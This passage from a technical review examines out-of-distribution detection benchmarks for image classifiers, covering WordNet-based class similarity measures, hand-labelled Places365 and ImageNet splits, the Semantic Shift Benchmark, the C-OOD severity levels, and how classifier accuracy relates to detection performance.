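Wu and Palmer proposed another measure in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection* (1994), where they used it to compare the meanings of verbs for translation between English and Chinese. It takes into account how specific the concepts are. In the form that MetaCPAN, a documentation site for Perl software, gives for WordNet, $c$ is the nearest common ancestor of $a$ and $b$, and $\text{depth}$ counts levels from the root, which has depth 1:

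$$\text{WuP}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\text{depth}(c)}{\text{depth}(a)+\text{depth}(b)}$$

Two kinds of terrier score close to 1 because they have a deep common ancestor, while concepts that share only the root as an ancestor score close to 0, but never exactly 0.

The Leacock-Chodorow measure uses the path again, but divides it by twice the depth $D$ of the whole taxonomy and takes a logarithm:

$$\text{LCh}(a,b) = -\ln\frac{p}{2D}$$

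Suppose two synsets are four links apart, so that five synsets lie on the path. (Dog and cat are this close: NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, the documentation of a Python language toolkit, gives them a path similarity of 0.2.) Suppose also that both are at depth 8, that their common ancestor is at depth 6, and that the taxonomy is 20 levels deep. The three scores are then

$$\text{Path} = \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.20, \qquad \text{WuP} = \tfrac{12}{16} = 0.75, \qquad \text{LCh} = -\ln\tfrac{5}{40} \approx 2.08$$

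The three measures add up to 3.03 and average 1.01. The Leacock-Chodorow term makes up more than two thirds of the sum. With $D = 20$, its maximum is $\ln 40$, or 3.69, while the maximum of the other two measures is 1. Dividing the term by its maximum would reduce it to 0.56 and the average to 0.50.

The average also counts path length twice. Since $\text{LCh} = \ln(2D) + \ln(\text{Path})$, the two path measures always rank pairs of synsets identically, and only Wu-Palmer adds other information. Packt's *Calculating WordNet Synset similarity*, a programming tutorial, recommends Wu-Palmer because the measures' ranges differ so much. When Recalcati and colleagues later measured how close the classifier's predictions came to the true labels, they averaged only Path and Wu-Palmer, because a measure that can exceed 1 could dominate the result. But they describe the benchmark as using all three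 measures and mention no rescaling.

The paper sets three cut-offs, T40, T45 and T50, which move 56, 90 and 140 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the ID side, respectively. It gives no scale for the 40, 45 and 50. Two reasons rule out the obvious reading, that they are minimum similarities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50.

One problem is the direction of the cut-off. A stricter similarity requirement should admit fewer classes, but the number of ID classes grows from T40 to T50. The counts fit a distance cut-off better, where a class counts as ID if its distance is below the cut-off. The paper calls its measure both a "distance metric" and a "similarity metric", so this reading is consistent with its wording.

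The size of the numbers is the other reason to think that Recalcati and colleagues probably rescaled something without reporting it. Packt's tutorial compares a cookbook with a dog and gets 0.07 for Path and 1.00 for Leacock-Chodorow. Even if the two had only the root in common, Wu-Palmer would add 0.13, and the unscaled average of the three scores would be 0.40. A cut-off that counts a cookbook as similar to a dog would surely have moved far more than 56 classes, since each ImageNet class needs only one similar scene among 365.

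It is also unclear how they reduced 365 similarities per ImageNet class to one. They may have taken the closest scene, which would be the more natural choice, or added up the distances to all known classes, as the earlier Semantic Shift Benchmark does. This matters to anyone who wants to repeat the procedure with other classes, but researchers who only want to test a detector can use the published data. Grains Politecnico's *FACETS_Datasets* has about 513,000 rows in a validation split and as many in a test split, which matches the total size of the seven sets.

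### Labels assigned by hand

For the two FACETS sets, Recalcati and colleagues judged the classes themselves. They also added SUN397, another collection of scenes, which shares 294 of its 397 classes with Places365. This let them test a detector on familiar scenes from an unfamiliar source, which helps separate a change of classes from a change of dataset.

They gave each SUN397 class a score from 0 to 3:

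| Score | Meaning | FACETS T1 | FACETS T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Places365 has a class with exactly this label | ID | ID |
| 1 | The class is related in meaning to a Places365 class | ID | ID |
| 2 | The class usually contains features typical of a Places365 class | OOD | ID |
| 3 | None of the above | OOD | OOD |

The only classes that T1 and T2 treat differently are the 32 SUN397 classes with a score of 2.

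Each ImageNet class is labelled as either ID or not ID. A class counts as ID if it appears in Places365 or shows an object that people typically associate with a Places365 scene. For example, a bed is ID because Places365 has bedrooms. This rule labels 356 ImageNet classes as ID in both sets, two and a half times as many as the loosest WordNet cut-off.

Much of the difference probably comes from objects like the bed. WordNet classifies a bed as furniture and a bedroom as a room, so the path between them is long. It handles alp and mountain well because an alp is a kind of mountain, but a tent is not a kind of campsite. Linguists distinguish similarity from relatedness, and a bed is related to a bedroom but not similar to it. *WordNet::Similarity* (Pedersen, Patwardhan and Michelizzi, 2004) offers three measures of relatedness and six of similarity, all based on WordNet. Recalcati and colleagues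 used only similarity measures and acknowledge that these miss relations between scenes and objects.

### ODIN and OODL

Recalcati and colleagues compared six detectors. The simplest are MSP and MaxLogit. The other four are MSP with a high temperature, ODIN, MaxLogit with ODIN's change to the image, and OODL.

ODIN runs each image through the network twice. After the first run it computes how the top softmax probability, at temperature $T$, would respond to a small change in each pixel. It then moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this probability:

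$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_T(x)\big)$$

The score is the top probability after the second run, $S_T(\tilde x)$. The method works if the change raises the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, as Liang and colleagues observed.

The size of the change, $\varepsilon$, needs tuning. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images and searched ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.004. Hsu and colleagues point out in *Generalized ODIN* (2020) that the original method therefore uses a separate $\varepsilon$ for every OOD dataset in a benchmark. They replace the search with one that needs only ID images.

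OODL works quite differently. Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, argued that a network's last layers learn to tell the known classes apart, which is not the same as telling known images from unknown ones. They looked for a better layer earlier in the network. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids, called channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern at every position in the image. OODL averages each channel over all positions. If channel $k$ is $w$ cells wide and $h$ cells high and has the value $f_{ijk}$ in cell $(i,j)$, the average is

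$$q_k = \frac{1}{wh}\sum_{i=1}^{w}\sum_{j=1}^{h} |f_{ijk}|$$

A one-class SVM then fits a boundary around these averages for the training images, and a new image counts as OOD if it falls too far outside. To choose the layer, Abdelzad and colleagues fit a boundary at every layer and keep the layer that best separates the ID images from some OOD dataset. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, they chose the same layer with each of four OOD datasets.

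The layer was always an early one. Abdelzad and colleagues explain that early layers respond to general properties of the image distribution and late layers to properties of particular classes. The averaging also discards where in the image a pattern occurs, leaving roughly a list of colours, edges and textures. A detector that uses this list should be good at recognising where an image came from but poor at recognising what it shows. OODL's published results are consistent with this. With a CIFAR-10 network it reached an AUROC of 98.71% on Tiny-ImageNet, 99.16% on LSUN and 98.85% on iSUN, but Ahmed and Courville's colour detector could also separate shrunken versions of these three datasets from CIFAR-10, without any access to shapes.

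### The reversal

The table gives the AUROC in percent for all six detectors, with the highest score in each row in bold.

| Test set | MSP | MSP, high temperature | MaxLogit | ODIN | MaxLogit with pixel shift | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (SVHN) | 94.79 | 99.02 | 99.02 | 97.82 | 97.82 | **99.81** |
| Inter-dataset | 64.40 | 69.79 | 69.79 | 65.73 | 65.74 | **71.30** |
| WordNet T40 | 63.99 | 68.91 | 68.91 | 64.84 | 64.85 | **70.93** |
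| WordNet T45 | 63.44 | 68.05 | 68.05 | 63.80 | 63.81 | **70.24** |
| WordNet T50 | 62.28 | 66.29 | 66.29 | 62.30 | 62.30 | **69.54** |
| FACETS T1 | 69.56 | **75.87** | **75.87** | 72.39 | 72.40 | 67.49 |
| FACETS T2 | 69.83 | **76.38** | **76.38** | 72.70 | 72.70 | 68.43 |

The six columns represent only about four distinct detectors, because two pairs have almost the same scores. The first pair is MSP at a high temperature and MaxLogit, whose results agree to the second decimal on every set. At a high temperature, MSP depends on the top logit minus the average logit, so the average logit probably varies little between images in this network. The second pair is the two detectors that shift the pixels.

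The pixel shift made results worse on all seven sets. On the inter-dataset set, ODIN was four points worse than the high temperature alone. Liang and colleagues' search includes $\varepsilon = 0$, which leaves the image unchanged, so ODIN tuned that way on similar images should not do so much worse. ODIN's low position in this table may result from a badly chosen $\varepsilon$, and is weak evidence of how well ODIN can perform.

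Recalcati and colleagues conclude that more realistic benchmarks change the ranking of detectors, and that scores based on the classifier's confidence may beat OODL on near-OOD images. OODL ranks first on five sets and last on two. But the other detectors keep the same order on every set, apart from a virtual tie between MSP and ODIN at T50. If each pair of near-identical detectors counts as one, the Spearman correlation between the rankings on the baseline and FACETS T1 is −0.2 with OODL and 1 without it.

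The ranking also stayed the same when classes were sorted using WordNet. OODL led MaxLogit by 1.5 points on the inter-dataset set and by 3.3 points at T50, so its lead grew as more of the close classes were reclassified. The ranking reversed only in the manually labeled sets.

Five detectors overtook OODL on the FACETS sets because the test had become easier for them, and OODL's own decline mattered less than the paper suggests. From T50 to FACETS T1, OODL lost 2 points, while MSP gained 7, MaxLogit almost 10 and ODIN 10. The five detectors did better on the FACETS sets than on any other set except the baseline, although Recalcati and colleagues describe detection as becoming still harder there, especially for OODL. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the five detectors cope better with difficult near-OOD images.

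### Why moving close classes to the ID side lowers the scores

Every detector scored lower on T50 than on the inter-dataset set, even though moving the closest ImageNet classes out of the OOD set removes the OOD images that should be hardest to detect.

The difference comes from the ID images. In the inter-dataset set, all ID images come from Places365 and all OOD images from ImageNet, so a detector can succeed by recognising which dataset an image comes from. At T50, 7,000 of the 25,250 ID images are from ImageNet, and the detector has to accept these while rejecting other ImageNet images.

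The AUROC can be used to estimate how hard this is, because with ID images from two sources it is the average of the two sources' separate AUROCs, weighted by their share of the images. Places365 supplies 72% of the ID images at T50. If MaxLogit ranked these as well as it did on the inter-dataset set (69.79%), the overall score of 66.29% implies about 57% for the ID images from ImageNet. The same calculation for T40 gives about 63%. These estimates are rough, because the OOD images also change a little between the sets, but they suggest that the classes added last were the least convincing as scenes.

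For OODL, the estimate at T50 is about 65%, higher than for MaxLogit. A detector that recognised only the source dataset would get 50%, so OODL must also respond to something else. An ImageNet picture of an alp looks more like a scene photograph than a close-up of a shoe does. Recalcati and colleagues also say OODL was the only detector whose decision function they trained separately for each dataset, which may have helped it with the new ID images.

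### What else changed in the FACETS sets

Recalcati and colleagues changed several things at once between T50 and FACETS T1. They replaced WordNet's sorting with their own, raised the number of ImageNet ID classes from 140 to 356, and added SUN397. SUN397 supplies 63% of the 74,001 ID images in T1, Places365 25% and ImageNet 12%. ImageNet supplies 90% of the OOD images.

The published image counts are enough to calculate what two artificial detectors would score if they identified the source dataset perfectly and did nothing else. One accepts only Places365 images, while the other accepts images from either scene collection and rejects everything from ImageNet. The table lists their AUROC in percent next to the actual scores of OODL and MaxLogit.

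| Test set | Accept only Places365 | Accept Places365 and SUN397 | OODL | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-dataset | 100 | 100 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| WordNet T40 | 93 | 93 | 70.9 | 68.9 |
| WordNet T45 | 90 | 90 | 70.2 | 68.1 |
| WordNet T50 | 86 | 86 | 69.5 | 66.3 |
| FACETS T1 | 62 | 89 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| FACETS T2 | 62 | 91 | 68.4 | 76.4 |

A detector that recognises Places365 in particular is heavily penalised on the FACETS sets, as Recalcati and colleagues intended when they added SUN397. But a detector can still score well by telling scene photographs from object photographs, and a scene classifier's logits are likely to do that well. MaxLogit's score falls and rises in the same places as the score of the detector that accepts both scene collections. OODL's score is closer to that of the detector that accepts only Places365, though it falls much less. A change of image source could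 therefore have produced the reversal even if the meaning of the classes had no effect. The evidence is only circumstantial, because the sorting of the ImageNet classes changed at the same time. Scoring the FACETS sets without SUN397, or adding SUN397 to the WordNet sets, would separate the two explanations.

Recalcati and colleagues also tested whether each score could pick out the Places365 images that the classifier had labelled wrongly. MSP did best, with an AUROC of 77.74%, and MaxLogit got 70.84%. OODL got 47.24%, slightly worse than guessing, which fits the view that its score has little to do with classes.

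Recalcati and colleagues also warn that the manual labels may reward the network's mistakes. Their graph of predictions shows that the classifier assigns most dogs and other domestic animals to "veterinarian office" or "kennel". Pets are much more common in the veterinarian's office than in other Places365 classes, so the classifier has apparently learned to use the animal and ignore the room. If an ImageNet animal class counts as ID because the animal is typical of some Places365 scene, a picture of that animal in a completely different setting also counts as ID. The classifier confidently assigns the picture to the wrong scene, MSP and MaxLogit score it as ID because of that confidence, and the benchmark counts the result as correct. OODL doesn't use the classifier's confidence, so it doesn't benefit from this error.

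### A different winner under the other metric

Measured by FPR@95, OODL had lost its lead before anyone sorted a class by meaning. Lower values are better.

| Test set | OODL | MaxLogit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (SVHN) | 0.37 | 4.50 | 22.36 |
| Inter-dataset | 80.83 | 79.67 | 86.85 |
| WordNet T40 | 82.06 | 81.27 | 87.22 |
| WordNet T45 | 83.19 | 82.15 | 87.64 |
| WordNet T50 | 85.37 | 85.30 | 88.66 |
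| FACETS T1 | 82.24 | 74.19 | 82.64 |
| FACETS T2 | 81.49 | 74.02 | 82.44 |

On the inter-dataset set, where the researchers had removed only the shared classes, MaxLogit already beats OODL by about a point on this metric, although OODL has the highest AUROC. MaxLogit therefore overtakes OODL when ImageNet photographs replace house numbers, which changes both the subject of the images and almost everything about how they look. OODL is never last, because MSP does slightly worse on both FACETS sets.

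Every detector has a very high error rate. Recalcati and colleagues don't state whether ID or OOD is the positive class. If it is ID, as in most of the work they build on, a threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images on the inter-dataset set also accepts about 80% of the OOD images, even with the best detector. A tagging system with any of these detectors would still mislabel most of the OOD images it received, and differences of a point or two between detectors would hardly matter to its users.

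### Where judging whole classes breaks down

Recalcati and colleagues used one ID dataset and one trained model, which they name as a limitation. The results of Roady and colleagues suggest that this limitation is serious, because their ranking of the detectors almost reversed when Places and ImageNet swapped roles.

Another limitation is that every image in a class gets the same ID or OOD label. ImageNet's photographers chose an object, not a setting, so one class can contain very different scenes, only some of which the classifier was trained on. For a scene classifier, an image of a bed should be ID if the bed is in a bedroom, but perhaps not if it is on a lorry. Recalcati and colleagues considered it impractical to inspect every image by hand and called for an automatic method.

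The same difficulty affects object classifiers when Places365 is the OOD set. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) presents a detector for CIFAR-10 that made more errors on Places365 than on any other test set. Some of the 100 Places365 images with the highest ID scores clearly showed objects from CIFAR-10 classes, namely horses, dogs, cars, trucks or airplanes. The paper argues that the detector was right to accept these images as ID. Labeling whole scene classes as ID or OOD could not have sorted them correctly, because a street belongs to the same Places365 class with or without a truck in it. The NINCO and ImageNet-OOD benchmarks instead check what individual images contain.

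Closeness in meaning also fails to predict some of the classifier's confusions. In one cluster of the prediction graph, the classifier labels towers, lighthouses and telescopes as "bank vault", which Recalcati and colleagues attribute to their round shape. Nothing in WordNet suggests that a scene classifier would find a telescope hard to recognise as foreign. A benchmark that selects its near-OOD classes by meaning alone would omit such cases or label them far-OOD.

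## The Semantic Shift Benchmark and C-OOD, which sort ImageNet-21K classes by distance

A detector tested on Places365 and ImageNet can succeed by recognising which collection an image came from. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem by taking the known and unknown classes from the same collection. In its Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K are ID, and the OOD classes come from the rest of ImageNet, sorted by their distance from the ID classes in WordNet. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) also sorts the remaining ImageNet classes, but by how confident each classifier is on images from them.

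Vaze and colleagues call their task open-set recognition, in which a classifier must label images of known classes and reject images of new ones. Rejecting the new classes is OOD detection limited to semantic shift.

### Adding up tree distances

The candidates come from ImageNet-21K-P, a version of ImageNet-21K that Ridnik and colleagues cleaned up and reduced to about 11,000 classes. For each candidate $u$ outside ImageNet-1K, Vaze and colleagues count the links in the hierarchy between $u$ and each ID class $k$, and add up the 1,000 counts:

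$$D(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{1000} d(u,k)$$

The Semantic Shift Benchmark sorts the candidate classes by $D(u)$ and selects 1,000 distant classes as the Easy split and 1,000 close ones as the Hard split, which later papers call SSB-hard. Each split has 50,000 images, as many as the ID set.

A total over all ID classes can hide a very close relative. Suppose there are only four ID classes:

| Foreign class | Distances to the four ID classes | Sum | Nearest |
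|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 12, 12, 12 | 38 | 2 |
| B | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 8 |

Class A and the first ID class are siblings, two links apart through their shared parent. Class B has no close relative among the ID classes, but the sum of its distances is lower, so it would enter the Hard split before A.

A simple tree produces these numbers. The four ID classes are six levels below the root in separate branches, A is beside the first of them, and B is two levels below the root in a fifth branch. B shares only the root with the ID classes. Its sum is low only because B is a general class with a short path to the root.

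The same effect occurs with 1,000 ID classes. Moving from a class to one of its subclasses shortens the path to each ID class beneath the subclass by one link and lengthens the path to every other ID class by one. If $n$ ID classes are beneath the subclass, the sum changes by $1000 - 2n$, so it falls only if the subclass contains more than half of all ID classes. Even moving down to "dog", which has 118 ID breeds beneath it, adds 764. (WordNet isn't a strict tree, because a synset can have several parents, so real totals will differ somewhat.) Specific classes are therefore less likely to enter the Hard split, although they are the most likely to have ID siblings.

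The obvious alternative is the distance to the nearest ID class, $\min_k d(u,k)$. It would put A far ahead of B and fill the Hard split with siblings of ID classes. However, parents and subclasses of ID classes, such as "bear", the parent of the ID class "brown bear", would top the list because they are only one link away. Designers would have to remove these first to avoid contamination. They would also need a way to break ties, since many classes would be two links from an ID class. The minimum also ignores how many ID classes are nearby, so a class with one ID sibling gets the same distance as a class with a hundred. An average over the nearest ten or so ID classes might be a reasonable compromise.

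The sum partly reflects difficulty. Vaze and colleagues observe that the Hard classes look far more like their closest ID class than the Easy classes do, and detectors do worse on the Hard classes.

### Birds, cars and aircraft

For the three smaller versions of the benchmark, Vaze and colleagues judged how close a foreign class was by its most similar ID class. Each version divides one dataset of closely related classes into ID and foreign classes. They chose such datasets because it is clear what counts as a class. A classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthairs may have learned to distinguish breeds, which would make a poodle a new class, or only to distinguish dogs from cats, which would not. When the training classes are 100 species of bird, there is little doubt that a class means a species.

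The bird photographs come from CUB, a dataset with labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. For each species, a vector $m$ records how often each attribute occurs, scaled to length one. The closeness of a foreign species $u$ is its highest similarity to any ID species:

$$s(u) = \max_{k \in \text{ID}} \; m_u \cdot m_k$$

Vaze and colleagues drew a million random selections of in-distribution (ID) species, kept the selection that left the hardest out-of-distribution species, and divided those out-of-distribution species into Easy, Medium and Hard.

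Stanford Cars class names give the make, model, type and year. Easy classes share only the make with an ID class, Medium classes share the make and model, and Hard classes differ only in the year. Medium and Hard were so alike that Vaze and colleagues merged them. They describe these splits as the most difficult to define, because cars with similar names don't always look alike. In FGVC-Aircraft, Easy variants share neither manufacturer nor family with any ID class, Medium variants share only the manufacturer, and Hard variants share the family. For example, the A330-300 would be Hard if the A330-200 were an ID class.

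| Dataset | ID classes | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| Cars | 98 | 76 | – | 22 |
| Aircraft | 50 | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |

These splits keep the image source nearly constant, which the Places365 benchmark did not, but they separate meaning from appearance less well than they control the source. The bird attributes are colours and shapes, so a poor score on Hard birds shows that detectors struggle with birds that look alike. Detectors would score just as poorly if taxonomy had no effect.

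ImageNet overlaps with all three datasets, so pretraining on it could expose a network to the "unknown" classes. The researchers therefore started from a network trained on Places images without labels.

### Detection on the Easy and Hard splits

Vaze and colleagues compared MaxLogit with ARPL+, which is the existing method ARPL with improved training. ARPL learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, which represents everything the class is not. An image is more likely to belong to a class the further its features are from that class's point. The table gives AUROC in percent. For birds and aircraft, Hard includes Medium.

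| Dataset | ARPL+, Easy | ARPL+, Hard | MaxLogit, Easy | MaxLogit, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 83.5 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 79.3 |
| Aircraft | 87.0 | 77.7 | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| ImageNet | 79.3 | 74.0 | 78.7 | 72.8 |

For cars, the open-set classification rate, which also requires the model to label ID images correctly, fell from 92.8% to 82.3% for ARPL+ and from 92.2% to 81.1% for MaxLogit.

Closer classes were harder on every dataset, by 5 to 11 points. MaxLogit led on birds and aircraft, and ARPL+ led on cars and ImageNet. This order held across all splits except in average precision on aircraft, where ARPL+ was 0.7 points ahead on the Medium split but behind on Easy and Hard. Vaze and colleagues call the difference between the methods negligible, which is fair for ImageNet but less so for birds and aircraft, where MaxLogit led by about four points without any special training.

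The number of foreign classes had little effect. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet classes lowered performance by about 0.6 points, a tenth of the gap between Easy and Hard.

Greater distance in meaning doesn't always make detection easier, though. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, MaxLogit reached 77.7% on CIFAR-10 images but only 73.5% on random noise. Vaze and colleagues take this as evidence that detecting new classes and detecting low-level changes may need different solutions.

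### Letting each model sort the classes

Galil and colleagues do without a measure of meaning. Their benchmark is for class-out-of-distribution detection, or C-OOD, which is their term for detecting images of new classes. It starts from ImageNet-21K and removes several kinds of unsuitable class: the ID classes themselves, their ancestors and descendants, duplicates (ImageNet has two separate "hen" classes), and parts or wholes of ID objects. "Pool table" goes because ImageNet-1K has "pool ball" and most pictures show both. Classes with fewer than 200 images also go. For a classifier $f$ and a detector score $\kappa$, the procedure is then:

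1. Take 200 images of each foreign class $y$ and set 50 aside for testing.
2. Compute the class's severity, its average score on the other 150 images:

$$s(y \mid f, \kappa) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x} \kappa(x \mid f)$$

3. Sort the foreign classes from lowest to highest severity.
4. Slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list, one class at a time, so that every position of the window gives one group.
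5. Pick the groups at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile. These are severity levels 0 to 10.
6. Measure the AUROC at each level, using the 50 test images per class against ImageNet's validation images.

A high severity means the classifier is confident about images it should reject. The separate test images matter because otherwise a few images that happened to get high confidence could put a class in level 10, and the same images would then count against the model in the test.

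Galil and colleagues ran this procedure on 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, with MSP as the score. Detection got worse for every model as severity rose, and was close to chance at level 10. A few classes, including the viceroy butterfly, were at level 10 for nearly all models. The viceroy resembles the monarch, an ID class, so closely that every model labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. The researchers keep such species by default because an expert can tell them apart, but users can exclude them, along with lookalike objects such as cue balls and ping-pong balls.

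Most other foreign classes appeared at each level for at least one of the 525 models. Galil and colleagues conclude that hardness is usually subjective. This is plausible, but a single model is enough to put a class at a level, so a typical model's sorting could still be close to the average.

### How the rankings moved with severity

For a fixed detector, the ranking of the 525 models was stable over most of the range. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the rankings at selected levels.

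| | Level 5 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Level 5 | | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Level 9 | | | 0.81 |

The correlation between any two of levels 1 to 8 is at least 0.84. Neighbouring levels share classes unless at least 11,000 survive the filtering, and this overlap would raise their correlations. Galil and colleagues advise that a few levels are usually enough for choosing a model, but that advice fails at level 10, which they recommend for applications with a low tolerance for risk.

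CLIP is the clearest example of a model whose rank changed between levels. Galil and colleagues gave it only the names of the ID classes and used the similarity between image and name as its score. Its best version beat 96% of the other models on average over all levels, but was below the median at level 10. They suggest, but didn't test, that the class names caused this. "Viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly" share a word, so CLIP may treat any butterfly as partly a monarch. If so, this is one of the few cases in which closeness of meaning, rather than appearance, makes detection harder.

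Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped most at levels 0 to 3. Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the outputs of another, was the best training method at most higher levels. As in the CIFAR tests, earlier exposure to the foreign classes may explain part of the benefit of pretraining.

Galil and colleagues compared detectors by repeating the whole procedure for each pair of model and detector. Switching from MSP to ODIN improved detection for most models and worsened it for others. With ViT-L/32-384, the Vision Transformer that did best at every level, the switch raised AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and 9% at level 10. For some other models, ODIN did worse as severity rose. MaxLogit was worse than MSP for most models but much better for Vision Transformers, and the best pair overall was ViT-L/32-384 with MaxLogit. Entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax spreads its probability,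 was better than MSP for the median model except at levels 7 to 9. MC dropout, which runs the network 30 times with random units switched off and takes the entropy of the average output, helped most at low levels.

So the order of detectors changes with difficulty, but how it changes depends on the network. ODIN's results also depend on its settings. Galil and colleagues used a temperature of 2 and a pixel shift of 0.00001 for every model, and chose these values for their average effect on seven of the models.

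### The same test for every model, or one for each

A fixed set of foreign classes has a clear advantage because every model is tested on the same images, which makes scores on SSB-hard directly comparable. Galil and colleagues object to fixed sets because of ImageNet-O, which was built from images that fooled ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, when it used MSP. All the other models in Galil and colleagues' study beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, so the set is hard mainly for the network used to select its images. SSB avoids this bias because its classes were chosen without a network. However, a class can be far away in WordNet and still confuse a model, as when a scene classifier took telescopes for bank vaults. SSB-hard will miss such a class, while C-OOD will put it at a high level.

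The price is that level 10 contains different classes for each model. Galil and colleagues argue that comparison is still possible at the extremes. Suppose model A scores higher on its own hardest group $Z$ than model B does on its own hardest group $K$. No group is harder for A than $Z$, so A must do at least as well on $K$:

$$\text{AUROC}(A,K) \ge \text{AUROC}(A,Z) > \text{AUROC}(B,K)$$

A therefore beats B on the same set of classes, $K$.

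The first inequality doesn't follow from the procedure, because the procedure sorts classes by average confidence, not AUROC. Suppose every ID image has a confidence of 0.8. A foreign class whose images all have a confidence of 0.7 has an AUROC of 100%. Another class, with half its images at 1.0 and half at 0.2, has a lower average confidence, 0.6, but an AUROC of 50%. The first class gets the higher severity although it is far easier to detect. Sorting by each class's own AUROC would fix the argument, because all classes contribute the same number of images, so a group's AUROC is the average of its classes' AUROCs.

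Even the repaired argument covers only B's hardest classes. B might still beat A on $Z$, and there is no such argument for levels 1 to 9. The detector comparisons have the same problem, since ODIN and MSP at level 10 are tested on different foreign classes even on the same network.

The fixed test is better evidence for ranking models or detectors, while the model-specific test is better for finding where a particular system will fail before someone deploys it. Galil and colleagues' data could also help answer whether meaning matters. Correlating each class's distance in WordNet with its average severity over 525 models would show how much of the difficulty that distance predicts.

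### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

In "Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?", Vaze and colleagues found that detection tends to be better when closed-set accuracy, the share of ID test images that the classifier labels correctly, is higher. In one experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, longer training, stronger image augmentation and other standard improvements raised accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2% and AUROC from 68.9% to 83.0%. Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of 57.7% for the MSP baseline, using a classifier trained for only 30 passes through the data. Some of the apparent progress of newer methods therefore came from comparing them with an undertrained classifier.

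Their explanation concerns the length of the feature vector. The logit of class $j$ is $w_j \cdot h(x)$, where $w_j$ is the class's weight vector, and the training loss for an image of class $c$ is

$$-\,w_c \cdot h(x) + \log \sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h(x)}$$

A longer feature vector $h(x)$ lowers the loss when the network classifies an image correctly and raises it when the network misclassifies the image, so the network learns to give uncertain images short vectors. Images of new classes also tend to get short vectors, and better training widens the gap in length between them and images of known classes. Vaze and colleagues prefer MaxLogit because the softmax removes much of this length information.

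Later studies give less clear results. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network that differed only in how they were trained, using 21 detectors and eight OOD sets, with SSB-hard among the near ones. Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76.19%, the level of the original ResNet-50, then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. The table lists the correlations between accuracy and AUROC. Vaze and colleagues use the Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, and the others use Spearman.

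| Study | Classifiers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vaze and colleagues | Three methods on several small datasets | 0.95 |
| | Training recipes on Tiny-ImageNet | 0.93 |
| | Different architectures, ImageNet Easy / Hard | 0.63 / 0.88 |
| | ResNets only, ImageNet Easy / Hard | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Galil and colleagues | 525 ImageNet models | 0.65 |
| | The most accurate fifth of them, by level | 0.34 to 0.43 |
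| Krumpl and colleagues | ResNet-50s up to baseline accuracy | 0.38 |
| | ResNet-50s at or above it | −0.08 |
| | All 56 | 0.04 |

The 0.95 correlation partly reflects differences between datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from unseen digits, while Tiny-ImageNet is hard in both respects, so pooling them produces a strong correlation even if accuracy has no influence within either dataset. Correlations within a single dataset are better evidence. They are high among networks that differ in size or basic training quality, but lower among networks that are already good. Vaze and colleagues also found that the trend on the small datasets was less clear at very high accuracy.

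The results of Krumpl and colleagues are compatible with the ResNet result, since a larger ResNet and a more elaborately trained ResNet-50 gain accuracy in different ways. Techniques such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, compress the features and narrow the range of the top logits, so ID and OOD images overlap more. This hurts detectors that depend on particular activation patterns. At high accuracy, performance declined clearly for ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, but hardly at all for GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers. The combination of training method and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. A detector's rank on SSB-hard with one standard classifier may therefore not hold for another of the same architecture.

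Two further papers differ on whether accuracy and OOD detection change together. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents a dataset of 3.1 million images, reports that training on less data lowered both. Detection fell most for near- and far-OOD classes and less for extreme or synthetic ones. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compares methods for training on wrongly labelled data. On CIFAR-100 with heavy label noise, several methods had similar accuracy but very different AUROC, and the best method on near-OOD sets was not always the best on far-OOD sets.

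Part of any correlation is simple arithmetic. If the classifier labels a share $a$ of the ID images correctly, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms compare correctly and wrongly labelled ID images with the OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues measured 90.72% and 67.70% for MSP. With those values, ten more points of accuracy would add 2.3 points to the AUROC even if every OOD image kept its score. For GRAM the two values are 89.67% and 89.66%, so the same gain in accuracy would add nothing. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall among correctly labelled images alone.

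### Rejecting what the classifier gets wrong

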